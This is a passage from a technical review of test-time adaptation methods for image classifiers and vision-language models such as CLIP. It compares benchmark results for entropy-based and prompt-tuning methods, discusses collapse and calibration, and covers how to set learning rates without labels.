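| AdaContrast | all | 27.5 | 69.2 |

EATA is an entropy method that skips uncertain and repetitive images and penalises large changes to important weights. CoTTA trains on a teacher model's predictions for several altered copies of each image, and occasionally resets some weights to their source values.

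On DomainNet-126, the two methods that update all weights did much better than the others, but they also use different losses, so updating more layers may not explain the whole gap. AdaContrast did poorly on ImageNet-C but had the best result of all methods tested on CIFAR-10-C, with 84.2%, so updating all weights can work on corruptions. The number of classes, 1,000 in ImageNet-C and ten in CIFAR-10-C, may affect AdaContrast more than the kind of shift does.

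For paintings or sketches, then, a method that updates all weights is worth including in the trial. It needs to be checked on labelled images, because the WideResNet results show that it can fail badly.

### Transformers

With a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, Rusak and colleagues found the opposite order. The unadapted model had an mCE of 62.3 on the 15 test corruptions. Adaptation lowered it to 51.8 when they updated the affine layers, 45.2 when they updated the linear layers, and 43.5 when they updated all weights.

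However, this experiment used the DINO loss rather than entropy minimisation or RPL. DINO trains networks without labels by teaching a student to match a teacher's soft labels for different views of the same image. The source model was trained with the same loss. DINO also has safeguards against giving every image the same output, so updating all the weights is less dangerous than it would be under plain entropy minimisation.

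The architecture is a second possible reason. A ResNet-50 normalises after every convolution, so its affine parameters can correct the signal at 53 points, and re-estimating its batch statistics already corrects part of the shift. ViT-S/16 has 25 normalisation layers and no batch statistics to re-estimate. Only about 19,000 of its roughly 22 million weights are affine parameters in those layers. The attention layers, which control how parts of the image combine, stay fixed unless the operator chooses to update them. The experiment changed both the loss and the architecture, so it can't separate their effects.

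Results with other losses suggest that transformers do not generally need a full update. Yu, Sheng and colleagues adapted a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, to the most severe level of ImageNet-C, where the source model classified 31.6% of images correctly. EATA reached 64.8% in a single pass by updating only the layer normalisation. SHOT, which updates everything except the classifier and can make several passes, reached 64.4%. CoTTA, which updates all weights, reached 44.4% in one pass, less than Tent's 51.1%.

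Here the loss mattered more than the number of weights updated. Tent and EATA changed the same layers, but their average accuracies were almost 14 points apart. Much of that gap came from snow and frost, where Tent classified 18.7% and 20.0% of the images correctly. After ten passes these accuracies had fallen to 0.9% and 0.5%, although Tent's average over all corruptions had risen to 53.2%.

### Batch normalisation against group normalisation

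To test the effect of the normalisation layer, Rusak and colleagues trained two versions of the same small WideResNet on CIFAR-10. One had batch normalisation and the other group normalisation, and their accuracies on clean images were close, at 95.0% and 94.3%. These are their errors on CIFAR10-C in percent:

| | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 25.8 | 18.6 |
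| Re-estimation | 18.7 | not possible |
| RPL | 15.1 | 18.4 |
| Entropy minimisation | 13.1 | 18.0 |

Without adaptation, the group-normalised network was clearly better than the batch-normalised one. Re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics closed the gap. Entropy minimisation then removed another 5.6 points of error from the batch-normalised network, but only 0.6 from the group-normalised one. So the advantage of batch normalisation came partly from re-estimation and partly from more effective training.

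Batch normalisation may help training by blocking one route to collapse. Suppose an update adds the same amount to a channel for every image in the batch. The batch mean rises by that amount and the next batch normalisation layer subtracts it, so the layer's output doesn't change. Group normalisation computes its statistics within one image, so the same increase can pass through and move all the scores in one direction, as in a collapse. Batch normalisation's protection is incomplete because each layer adds its own shift β after the subtraction. Batch-normalised networks do collapse when the learning rate is too high.

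A BigTransfer ResNet-50, which also has group normalisation, gained just as little on ImageNet-C. RPL lowered its mCE from 55.0 to 54.4, but entropy minimisation raised it to 56.4. Entropy minimisation had slightly improved the same model on the hold-out corruptions, from 49.6 to 48.8. When gains are this small, settings that help slightly on one set of corruptions can cause net harm on another.

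Rusak and colleagues concluded from these results in 2022 that self-learning works better with batch normalisation, and the evidence supports this for the losses they tested.

### Whether the layer or the loss was the limit

Newer losses achieve much larger gains than Tent on group-normalised networks. In June 2026, Nielen and colleagues published results for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, using shuffled images and batches of 64. Tent raised accuracy from 31.4% to 32.2%. DSBR, which gives less weight to images whose predicted class is common, raised it to 48.8% with its default setting and 49.7% with a slow running average.

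The next table compares these results with those of Yu, Sheng and colleagues for a batch-normalised ResNet-50 after one pass at the same severity and batch size. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2 | 31.4 |
| Re-estimation | 31.7 | not possible |
| Tent | 43.8 | 32.2 |
| SAR | 45.9 | 36.7 |
| Best method in each comparison | 48.3 (EATA) | 49.7 (DSBR) |

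As on CIFAR10-C, re-estimating the normalisation statistics brings the batch-normalised network to about the level of the unadapted group-normalised one. Tent then adds 12 points to the batch-normalised network and less than one point to the group-normalised one, but when each uses its best loss, they finish within 1.4 points of each other. That gap means little because the networks come from different training runs and the two research groups tested different methods.

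ROID and DeYO also got past Tent's limit in the same tests as DSBR. The group-normalised network reached 46.8% with ROID, which favours images with less typical predictions and keeps averaging the adapted weights with the source weights. It reached 44.1% with DeYO, but results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points compared with 0.1 for DSBR.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with a ResNet-26 on CIFAR10-C. Online Tent lowered the error of the batch-normalised version from 44.3% to 21.7%, but raised that of the group-normalised version from 30.9% to 36.8%. SHOT, whose loss also rewards varied predictions across a batch, reduced the errors to 21.0% and 20.8% respectively. Zhao and colleagues used the test labels to choose settings for the batch-normalised version, but describe those for the group-normalised version as common practice, so better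 settings might have reduced the harm from Tent. SHOT did about equally well on both versions despite this difference.

Transformers also lack batch statistics, yet Tent raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 39.8% to 51.9% in tests by Nielen and colleagues. This is further evidence that missing batch statistics are not the obstacle.

Group normalisation therefore limited plain entropy minimisation, and probably RPL, but not adaptation in general. It is still unknown whether batch normalisation would improve adaptation with a loss like DSBR. Running DSBR on batch-normalised and group-normalised versions of the same network, trained in the same way, would answer that.

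A batch-normalised network with re-estimated statistics is still the simplest option when batches are large, shuffled and drawn from one source. Small or mixed batches make those statistics unreliable, so if they may occur, a group- or layer-normalised network with a loss that guards against collapse is the better choice.

### Networks with stronger pre-training

Self-learning has less to correct in a network that already handles corrupted images well. Rusak and colleagues measured this effect in networks trained in very different ways. The table gives mCE on the test corruptions of ImageNet-C, and its last column gives RPL's improvement as a share of the source model's mCE.

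| Network and training | Source model | Re-estimation | RPL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 76.7 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 34% |
| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 53.6 | not given | 41.7 | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 35% |
| ResNeXt-101, strong augmentation | 44.5 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 21% |
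| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 28.3 | not tested | 22.0 | 22% |

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. The strong version here combines AugMix, which blends several altered copies into one, with DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a damaged image-processing network. Noisy Student is itself a form of pseudo-labelling. A teacher model labels 300 million web images, and a student model trains on them with added noise.

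The gain shrank from 26.2 mCE points for the plain ResNet-50 to 6.3 for EfficientNet-L2. As a share of the starting mCE, it fell from about a third for the two plain networks to about a fifth for each of the four stronger ones. Model size does not explain the pattern. The plain ResNeXt-101 has more than three times as many weights as the plain ResNet-50 and benefited about equally, while DenseNet-161, which is close to ResNet-50 in size, improved by 29%, from 66.4 to 47.0.

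Re-estimation left the Instagram network's mCE practically unchanged, so almost all of its 10.8-point improvement came from training. A network pre-trained on billions of varied pictures probably has statistics that already suit many conditions. If re-estimation has no effect in a trial with such a network, the operator should still test self-learning.

The benefit also depends on how severe the corruption is. For the strong-augmentation networks and EfficientNet-L2, most of the improvement came at severities 4 and 5, whereas the plain networks also improved clearly under milder corruption. An operator whose strong model encounters only light fog should therefore expect little improvement.

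Self-learning can help even less if pre-training has already used unlabelled images from the new conditions. On CIFAR10-C, entropy minimisation lowered the error of an ordinary WideResNet from 24.2% to 11.2%, but that of a same-sized network pre-trained with DANN only from 29.7% to 28.5%. DANN trains a network jointly on labelled clean images and unlabelled corrupted ones, and tries to make the two kinds indistinguishable to it. Rusak and colleagues did not tune DANN's training, so the high starting error may make the method look worse than it is.

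The table can also help an operator choose a network, since final accuracy matters more than the gain from adaptation. The ResNeXt-101 trained with strong augmentation had an mCE of 38.0 after re-estimation alone, better than the 43.2 of the plain ResNeXt-101 after RPL. EfficientNet-L2 without any adaptation beat all the smaller networks after RPL. An operator who can use a stronger source model should do so before trying self-learning, because switching models carries no risk of collapse and self-learning can still improve the result.

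### Whether augmentation spoils later adaptation

Zhao and colleagues warn that good augmentation practice can harm adaptation. They trained ResNet-26 models on CIFAR-10 with five policies: no augmentation, random crops and flips, MixUp (which blends pairs of images and their labels), AugMix, and PixMix (which mixes in fractals and other patterns). They saved versions at different stages of training and adapted these to CIFAR10-C, as in their test of starting accuracy.

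AugMix and PixMix made the unadapted networks much more accurate on corrupted images, but most of their lead over the other augmentation policies disappeared after adaptation. The same happened with a WideResNet and a compact transformer. Among the fully trained networks, those trained with AugMix and PixMix were still the most accurate after adaptation, so the smaller lead is no reason to avoid augmentation.

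Some results from Rusak and colleagues fit this account. Training with RPL lowered the mCE that remained after re-estimation by 13.6 points for the plain ResNeXt-101, but by only 3.2 points for the version with strong augmentation. Augmentation and self-learning seem to correct many of the same errors, so whichever is applied second has fewer left to correct.

This overlap should be smaller when the shift is unlike the augmentations, and results on ImageNet-D give some support for that. On sketches, RPL lowered the error of the ResNet-50 trained with strong augmentation by 13.9 points and that of the plain ResNet-50 by 9.0, even though the plain model started from a higher error. The plain model improved more on clip art (12.4 points against 11.4) and paintings (7.3 against 5.3). The model trained with strong augmentation had the lower final error on all three styles.

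CIFAR10-C provides a counterexample even for corruptions. After re-estimation, entropy minimisation reduced the error of an AugMix-trained WideResNet by 2.3 points, but that of a larger WideResNet trained without AugMix by only 1.1 points. The comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in size, but it shows that self-learning can still help a model trained with augmentation.

### A classifier trained on the wrong class proportions

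Another weakness in a source model is easy to overlook, because it lies in the last layer, which Tent never changes. Zhao and colleagues took a network that produced good embeddings and retrained only its last layer, on data in which some classes were much more common than others. They then adapted the model to CIFAR10-C streams with various class proportions. The figures are errors in percent:

| Class proportions in the stream | Source model | Re-estimation | Tent | SHOT |
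|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the retraining data | 12.6 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Equally uneven, but different classes common | 96.5 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| All classes equally common | 76.1 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 67.4 |

When the proportions matched, SHOT more than halved the error and Tent nearly halved it. When they did not match, Tent made the model worse. SHOT helped somewhat on the balanced stream, but the model still misclassified two-thirds of the images.

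Even a model with good embeddings can adapt badly if its last layer strongly favours certain classes, because entropy minimisation tends to reinforce that bias. The operator should therefore check how often each class occurred in the last layer's training data. If those proportions are far from the ones expected in use, retraining the last layer on balanced labelled data is a better first step than adapting the other layers.

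### Newer and larger networks

The pre-training comparison dates from 2022 and used mostly convolutional networks. *Tempora* (2026), which tested a range of adaptation methods on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, shows gains on a stronger transformer too, as long as there is a shift to correct. On the drawings and other renditions of ImageNet-R, the best method raised ResNet-50 from 36.2% to 46.0% and ViT-B/16 from 59.5% to 66.2%. The transformer gained fewer points, but in both cases adaptation removed about a sixth of the errors. On the new photographs of ImageNetV2, no method improved on the source accuracy of either ResNet-50 (63.2%) or ViT-B/16 (75.5%).

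These are the best results from a range of methods, and an operator without labels could not have known which to pick. A poor choice of method can still harm a stronger network. On ViT-B/16, one method lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R to 52.7%, and the method that did best on ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 0.9 points.

In tests by Nielen and colleagues, DSBR improved the transformer more than the convolutional network on severe corruptions, even though the transformer started with higher accuracy. ViT-B/16 rose from 39.8% to 64.9%, a gain of 25.1 points, while the group-normalised ResNet-50 gained 18.3 points. On their four medical collections, the ResNets gained more, averaging 4.2 points compared with 2.6 for the transformers. The two types of network started with similar accuracies on two of those collections, so higher starting accuracy can't be the general explanation for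 which network gains more.

Larger backbones such as DINOv3, a successor to the DINO model above, need to be tested separately because results from ViT-B/16 may not carry over to them. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights, far fewer than the largest of these backbones. Tests that use such a backbone only as a helper do not show how well it adapts. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), for example, only CLIP adapts, and replacing its DINOv2 helper with DINOv3 or another model changed accuracy on CIFAR10-C by at most one point.

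## Adapting vision-language models such as CLIP

The networks discussed so far end in a layer trained for a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, so an operator can change the classes by writing new texts. Self-learning can change the texts as well as the network.

### How CLIP classifies

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and training on images with captions brought the features of matching pairs close together. To set up a classifier, the operator writes one text per class, such as "a photo of a dog". The model then measures the cosine similarity s(j) between the image's features and those of each class text, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A temperature τ converts the similarities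 into probabilities:

p(j) = exp(s(j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(k)/τ)

Zero-shot CLIP, which classifies images without labelled examples of the classes, is the source model that adaptation must improve on. Its temperature is about 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce confident predictions. For example, similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 give probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, sort more than 20 adaptation methods by what they update:

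- Some methods train parameters. TPT changes the prompt (the words around the class name), TPS shifts the features of each class text, and BATCLIP updates normalisation layers in both encoders.
- Others store features from earlier images. TDA keeps features of test images that it classified confidently, and raises a class's score when a new image resembles the ones stored under that class.
- A third group, which includes ZERO and MTA, stores and trains nothing, and combines predictions for several altered copies of the image.

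Methods that store features take no gradient steps, but they still use pseudo-labels, because they store each feature under a predicted class. A wrong pseudo-label can affect later predictions for as long as it stays in the store.

### Test-time prompt tuning

TPT comes from Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*. They chose to update the prompt because this leaves both encoders intact, whereas fine-tuning CLIP's weights can make it worse on new kinds of image. For each image, the method works as follows:

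1. Make N altered copies of the image, called views, for example by cropping it at random.
2. Classify every view and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep only the fraction ρ of views with the lowest entropy, since a crop may have cut out the object. With 64 views and ρ = 0.1, six remain.
4. Average the class probabilities of the remaining views and compute the entropy of this average.
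5. Change the prompt by a gradient step that lowers this entropy. The step acts on the vectors that represent "a photo of a" inside the text encoder, so the new prompt need not correspond to real words.
6. Classify the image with the new prompt, then restore the original prompt for the next image.

TPT minimises the entropy of the average prediction over several views, because they all show the same image. This entropy equals the mean entropy of the views plus a measure of how much they disagree. For example, if two views give probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), their mean entropy is 0.556, but their average, (0.55, 0.45), has an entropy of 0.688. The difference of 0.132 comes from disagreement, so TPT can lower its loss by making the views more confident or by making them agree. Batch-diversity terms instead raise the entropy of an average prediction, because a batch contains different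 images.

MEMO uses the same loss as TPT, but it updates the whole network and averages the predictions for all views. TPT resets the prompt after each image, so its errors can't build up over a stream of images.

Shu and colleagues reported that test-time prompt tuning (TPT) improved accuracy over zero-shot CLIP by an average of 3.6 points on natural shifts, and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A. When Huang and colleagues reran TPT on four ImageNet variants, accuracy rose 2.7 points, from 57.2% to 59.9%.

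Taking 20 gradient steps instead of one raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. With a single step, using more views added up to 3.8 points, and selecting confident views added about 3 points. The choice and number of views therefore matter about as much as the optimisation, which raises the question of whether the gradient step is needed.

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, argued that prompt tuning is not needed at test time. Their method, MTA, finds the point where the features of an image's augmented views are most densely packed and classifies that point. They reported that it was more accurate than test-time prompt tuning and much faster. ZERO is simpler still. It takes the top class from each confident view and predicts the most common one.

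### The 2025 benchmark

Claims like these are hard to compare when each paper uses its own prompts, starting weights and copied baseline results. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore ran eight methods that adapt to one image and seven online methods under the same conditions. Every method started from the same weights and the prompt "a photo of a [CLASS]". Each single-image method had 64 views, and the online methods received the images one at a time in the same order. For other settings, the study used the values recommended by each method's developers.

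The tests covered ImageNet, four variants of it, and ten specialised datasets with subjects such as pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images. None contained artificially corrupted images. The table gives accuracies in percent for CLIP with a ResNet-50, except in the last column, which gives the calibration error on the specialised datasets.

| Method | Specialised datasets | ImageNet variants | Calibration error |
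|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 55.8 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| TPT | 57.8 | 43.8 | 11.3 |
| C-TPT | 57.4 | 42.7 | 6.6 |
| MTA | 56.8 | 43.9 | 12.2 |
| ZERO | 55.8 | 44.2 | not applicable |
| TPS | 56.9 | 43.8 | 21.2 |
| TDA (online) | 58.1 | 42.2 | 9.2 |
| BoostAdapter (online) | 58.6 | 44.9 | 17.3 |
| ECALP (online) | 59.4 | 42.5 | 32.2 |

C-TPT adds a term to TPT that pushes the class texts' features apart. BoostAdapter stores features of earlier images and of confident views of the current one. ECALP links test images and class texts in a graph and spreads labels along the links.

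With this network, no later single-image method beat TPT on the specialised datasets, and the best one led by only 0.4 points on the ImageNet variants. Sheng and colleagues conclude that progress since TPT has been marginal, though their results for transformers are more favourable to the later methods. On the ImageNet variants, ZERO beat TPT by 1.7 points with ViT-B/16, by 2.9 with the coarser ViT-B/32, and by 4.2 with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. But on the specialised datasets, ZERO lowered SigLIP's accuracy by 2.5 points, mostly because its accuracy on satellite images fell from 41.3% to 24.5%.

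The benchmark supports the claim that MTA is fast. For 1,000 ImageNet images, MTA took 124 seconds and used 1.5 GB of memory, compared with 442 seconds and 14.7 GB for TPT. Its accuracy advantage depended on the network and the data. With ViT-B/16, the two methods tied on the specialised datasets, and MTA was 0.7 points more accurate on the ImageNet variants.

Online methods were stronger on the specialised datasets. ECALP reached 68.0% with ViT-B/16, compared with 64.9% for TPT and 63.7% for zero-shot CLIP. A stream of flower or aircraft pictures contains many similar images, so earlier ones help classify later ones.

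Adaptation also worked less well on fine-tuned versions of CLIP. On TeCoA, a version trained to resist adversarial images, all but one of the single-image methods tested lowered accuracy. DPE, an online method that had raised ordinary CLIP's accuracy by 1.8 points, cut TeCoA's average accuracy from 36.2% to 18.2% and its accuracy on pets from 76.0% to 2.8%. Gains measured on the original CLIP are therefore not a reliable guide to how adaptation will affect a fine-tuned version.

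### Confidence, unknown classes and attacks

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Sheng and colleagues sort predictions into 20 bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of images. If a model is 90% confident on average in a band and right on 70% of the images, the gap is 20 percentage points.

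Calibration error rose with every method for which it was computed. TPT gained two points of accuracy on the specialised datasets but doubled the calibration error. ECALP, the most accurate method on those datasets, had the largest calibration error. On aircraft, it was right 16.9% of the time with a calibration error of 73.1, which would put its average confidence near 90%. C-TPT kept most of TPT's accuracy gain and added only 0.9 points of calibration error, so it is the better choice when people or other software act on the confidence scores.

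Overconfidence also makes unfamiliar objects harder to detect. Sheng and colleagues removed half the names from each specialised dataset's class list and checked whether the model was less confident on images of the missing classes. The ROC-AUC for detecting these images was 66.2% for zero-shot CLIP and between 62.1% and 65.6% after single-image adaptation.

In this benchmark, robustness means resistance to adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. Images designed to fool zero-shot ViT-B/16 reduced its accuracy to 1.8%. On the same images, TPT reached 1.9% and ZERO reached 37.7%. ZERO probably did better because it combines many altered views of each image, and altering an image disrupts the attack. The attacks did not target the adapted systems, so an attacker who knew the adaptation method might reduce their accuracy further.

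### Natural shifts and corruption need different updates

Huang and colleagues included ImageNet-C in their tests. They used CLIP with ViT-B/16, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

| Method | What changes | Four ImageNet variants | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPT | prompt | 59.9 | 25.6 |
| TPS | features of class texts | 63.0 | 27.4 |
| BATCLIP | normalisation layers | 57.5 | 30.9 |
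| ECALP | stored features | 60.2 | 29.8 |
| ZERO | nothing, views vote | 60.9 | 23.0 |

TPT barely improved accuracy on corrupted images, and voting over views reduced it. This is probably because every view of a noisy image is also noisy, and a new prompt can't correct the image encoder's features. BATCLIP, which updates the image encoder, had the largest gain on corrupted images but almost none on the natural shifts. An operator should therefore start with methods that use views or class texts for drawings or new photographs, and with methods that update the normalisation layers for fog or sensor noise.

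The size of a method's lead also depends on who ran the test. With the same network and image sets, TPS beat TPT by 3.1 points here but by only 1.0 in Sheng and colleagues' benchmark.

### How corruption leads to collapse

Updating the normalisation layers brings back the risk of collapse. Two methods from 2025, Mint and ClipTTA, each address part of the problem, as Kang and Guo describe in their paper on CAMA. Mint found that corruption moves CLIP's image features closer together, which the paper calls feature compression, and it responds by increasing the variance between the predicted classes. ClipTTA found that entropy minimisation on corrupted images concentrates CLIP's predictions on a few classes, and it replaces entropy with a contrastive loss, the kind used to train CLIP.

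Kang and Guo connect the two findings with two propositions. The first covers compression. Suppose all image features in a batch lie within a distance ε of one direction, and the class text closest to that direction leads the runner-up by ρ in similarity. An image's similarity to any text can differ from that of the common direction by at most ε, so the lead can shrink by at most 2ε. If ρ is larger than 2ε, every image ranks the same class first, and with K classes its average probability is at least

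1 − (K − 1) · exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

With ten classes, τ = 0.01, ρ = 0.08 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.978.

The other proposition is the lower bound described earlier, which applies when the model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch. At a mean entropy of 0.1, that class's average probability is at least exp(−0.1), or about 0.905.

In Kang and Guo's measurements before adaptation, features are not compressed as strongly as the first proposition requires. Severe Gaussian noise raised the average cosine between the features of two CIFAR-10 images from 0.79 to 0.92. Even at 0.92, some features must lie at least 0.29 from any common direction, so the condition would require a lead of more than 0.57, far larger than the gaps between class texts in CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP also classified 37.9% of the noisy images correctly, compared with the 10% it would have scored by ranking one class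 first every time. The proposition therefore describes the extreme case, and Kang and Guo note that weaker compression concentrates the predictions only partly. The remaining concentration has to come from the feedback loop known from ordinary classifiers.

Their experiments support this sequence. Across the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, zero-shot accuracy tended to fall more when the features were more compressed (correlation 0.91). Tent collapsed on the four corruptions where the features were on average most compressed, assigning 80% of the images to one class. On the other 11, Tent spread the features out again.

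Tent raised CLIP's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 61.2% to 62.0%, but this average combines large gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 84.8% on weather corruptions and fell from 44.7% to 24.0% on noise. RPL reached only 24.5% on noise, so giving less weight to unlikely labels does not prevent this failure.

### CAMA on seven models

CAMA minimises entropy while pulling the average prediction of each batch towards a reference distribution over the classes. It updates the affine parameters in both encoders. It sets λ, the strength of the pull, by comparing the gradients of the two terms on the first few batches, and then reduces λ if a batch has few images relative to the number of classes. On ImageNet-C, with 64 images per batch and 1,000 classes, λ ended up between 1.00 and 1.15, so the loss was nearly the same as plain mutual information.

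Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language models at corruption severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and a subset of ImageNet-C with 5,000 images per corruption. Every method made one update per batch, and they reset the model between corruptions. The table gives accuracies in percent for two of the benchmarks.

| Model | CIFAR-10-C: zero-shot | Tent | CAMA | ImageNet-C: zero-shot | Tent | CAMA |
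|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 79.5 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 34.9 |
| SigLIP | 59.0 | 59.9 | 78.4 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 37.2 |
| MetaCLIP | 75.9 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 31.5 | 33.0 | 39.9 |
| EVA-CLIP | 81.1 | 81.7 | 90.7 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 50.4 |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 64.2 | 41.5 | 78.6 | 27.2 | 12.3 | 38.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.1 | 12.1 | 58.3 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 13.0 | 64.0 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 24.7 |

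Tent collapsed on all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions with the two ResNets and on none with MetaCLIP, so whether it collapses depends heavily on the model. CAMA was the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10-C, where ClipTTA reached 66.5%. With CLIP ViT-B/16, CAMA beat the next-best method by 5.6, 4.2 and 2.5 points on the three benchmarks.

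The comparison may be unfair to ClipTTA, whose released version makes ten updates per batch. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 68.2% to 75.9% when it ran through all the corruptions without a reset, which suggests that it benefits from more updates.

CAMA also worked on ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-10 from 81.0% to 90.5%, compared with 82.8% for Tent.

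The method assumes that each batch has roughly the same class mix as the whole stream. On CIFAR-10-C streams strongly ordered by class, its accuracy fell to 56.0%, below that of zero-shot CLIP. Adding some images from a memory of 600 earlier ones to each batch raised accuracy to 67.2%.

Less obviously, CAMA also assumes that the classes are about equally common. It estimates the reference class shares from the stream, but with ten classes, its smoothing constants limit the largest share to at most 17% more than the smallest. A wildlife camera that classifies frames as empty or containing an animal would need a ratio of four to one if 80% of its frames were empty. Operators with strongly unequal classes should test CAMA on labelled images first.

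### Segmentation from a text prompt

Vision-language models can also outline an object the user names. The model classifies each pixel as object or background by comparing its features with one text for each class. The object often covers only a small part of the picture, so background pixels have far more influence on a shared update.

*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) proves that this imbalance can be enough to erase the object from the prediction. In its simplified model, background pixels start with a score of −a and object pixels with a score of a, and the update adds the same amount to every score. If background pixels are in the majority and a is at most 0.77 (68% confidence), entropy minimisation eventually labels every pixel as background. This happens at any learning rate and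 with even the smallest majority.

Real prompt updates came close to this model. On photographs of skin lesions, 99.2% of the change in scores after one entropy step was a shift common to all pixels (measured by squared size). The researchers then compared methods on 16,486 pairs of an image and a named object, with a reset after each. The figures are Dice scores, where 1 is a perfect outline:

| Method | Skin lesions | Everyday objects (VOC) | Prominent objects (DUTS) | Pets |
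|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.486 | 0.532 | 0.200 | 0.610 |
| Tent | 0.427 | 0.542 | 0.184 | 0.627 |
| TPT, adapted to pixels | 0.006 | 0.253 | 0.087 | 0.700 |
| WATT | 0.295 | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.529 |
| BAPA | 0.587 | 0.578 | 0.296 | 0.783 |

The pixel version of TPT lost almost every skin lesion but improved the outlines of pets. Pets often fill most of the frame, so labelling more pixels as the majority class may have helped here. If a pet fills half the picture, labelling every pixel as pet gives a Dice score of 0.67.

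The paper's proposed remedy, BAPA, replaces entropy with pseudo-labels. It selects the most confident 20% of pixels in each predicted class, gives the two classes equal total weight, and updates only the features of the two texts. It repeats the selection after each of its 20 steps. Without the equal weighting, the score on skin lesions was 0.003 instead of 0.587, so the balancing accounts for the improvement. The tests used one family of models, and WATT, which averages weights adapted with different prompts, did better on DUTS. BAPA also depends on the initial outline. If the model finds no object pixels at first, the object's part of the loss is zero, and BAPA has no examples to recover the object from.

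## Setting the learning rate and other settings without labels

An operator who has chosen a model, a loss and the layers to update still has to set several numbers, most importantly the learning rate, which scales each update, and the number of updates per batch. In ordinary training, developers try several values and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on labelled validation images. Deployment images have no labels, so the operator has to choose another way.

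### How much the settings matter

Zhao and colleagues varied both numbers for Tent on CIFAR10-C images with Gaussian noise. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Learning rate | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 4 updates | 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.001 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 33.7 |
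| 0.01 | 66.7 | 62.3 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 19.4 |

The best combination reached 73.7% accuracy and the worst 14.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Most of the variation followed the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates per batch, which is roughly the total amount of updating per batch. A product of 0.005 gave 73.3% with one update and 73.7% with five. Dividing that product by five lowered accuracy by about four points, to 69.6%, while multiplying it by five lowered accuracy by about forty, to 33.7%. An operator in doubt should therefore choose the lower rate.

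A learning rate that suits one method can be bad for another. With one update at a rate of 0.005, SHOT reached 57.8% on the same images, compared with Tent's 73.3%. The best rate also depends on the source model. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025), the best rate for Tent on ImageNet-C was 0.001 for a model pre-trained with DINO and 0.000001 for one pre-trained with MoCo, both of which train without labels. The researchers chose these rates by the lowest test error, which is oracle selection. The MoCo rate was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have been better.

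Settings have to be judged over a whole stream, because choosing them one batch at a time can fail even with true labels. Zhao and colleagues ran SHOT for up to 50 updates on each batch and used the labels to keep the best version of the model. Accuracy improved for the first few batches and then dropped quickly, because each batch started with a model fitted too closely to the previous ones.

### Selection rules and their scores

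Cygert and colleagues compared five rules that use no labels from the target images. They ran every candidate setting through the whole stream and then let each rule pick one:

- Source accuracy picks the adapted model that does best on labelled images like those used in training.
- Another dataset means using the settings that worked best on a different, labelled benchmark. This was ImageNet-C, or CIFAR100-C when ImageNet-C was the target.
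- Entropy picks the run with the most confident predictions.
- Consistency picks the run whose predictions change least when the images are altered, for example by blur or a change of colour.
- Neighbourhood density picks the run in which each image's embedding lies close to many others with similar predictions.

They also tested selection with labels for 100 random target images. The table gives accuracies in percent on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, where the source model scored 17.97%:

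| Selection rule | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 27.98 | 28.87 | 33.29 | 24.17 |
| Another dataset | 31.08 | 14.60 | 31.81 | 23.93 |
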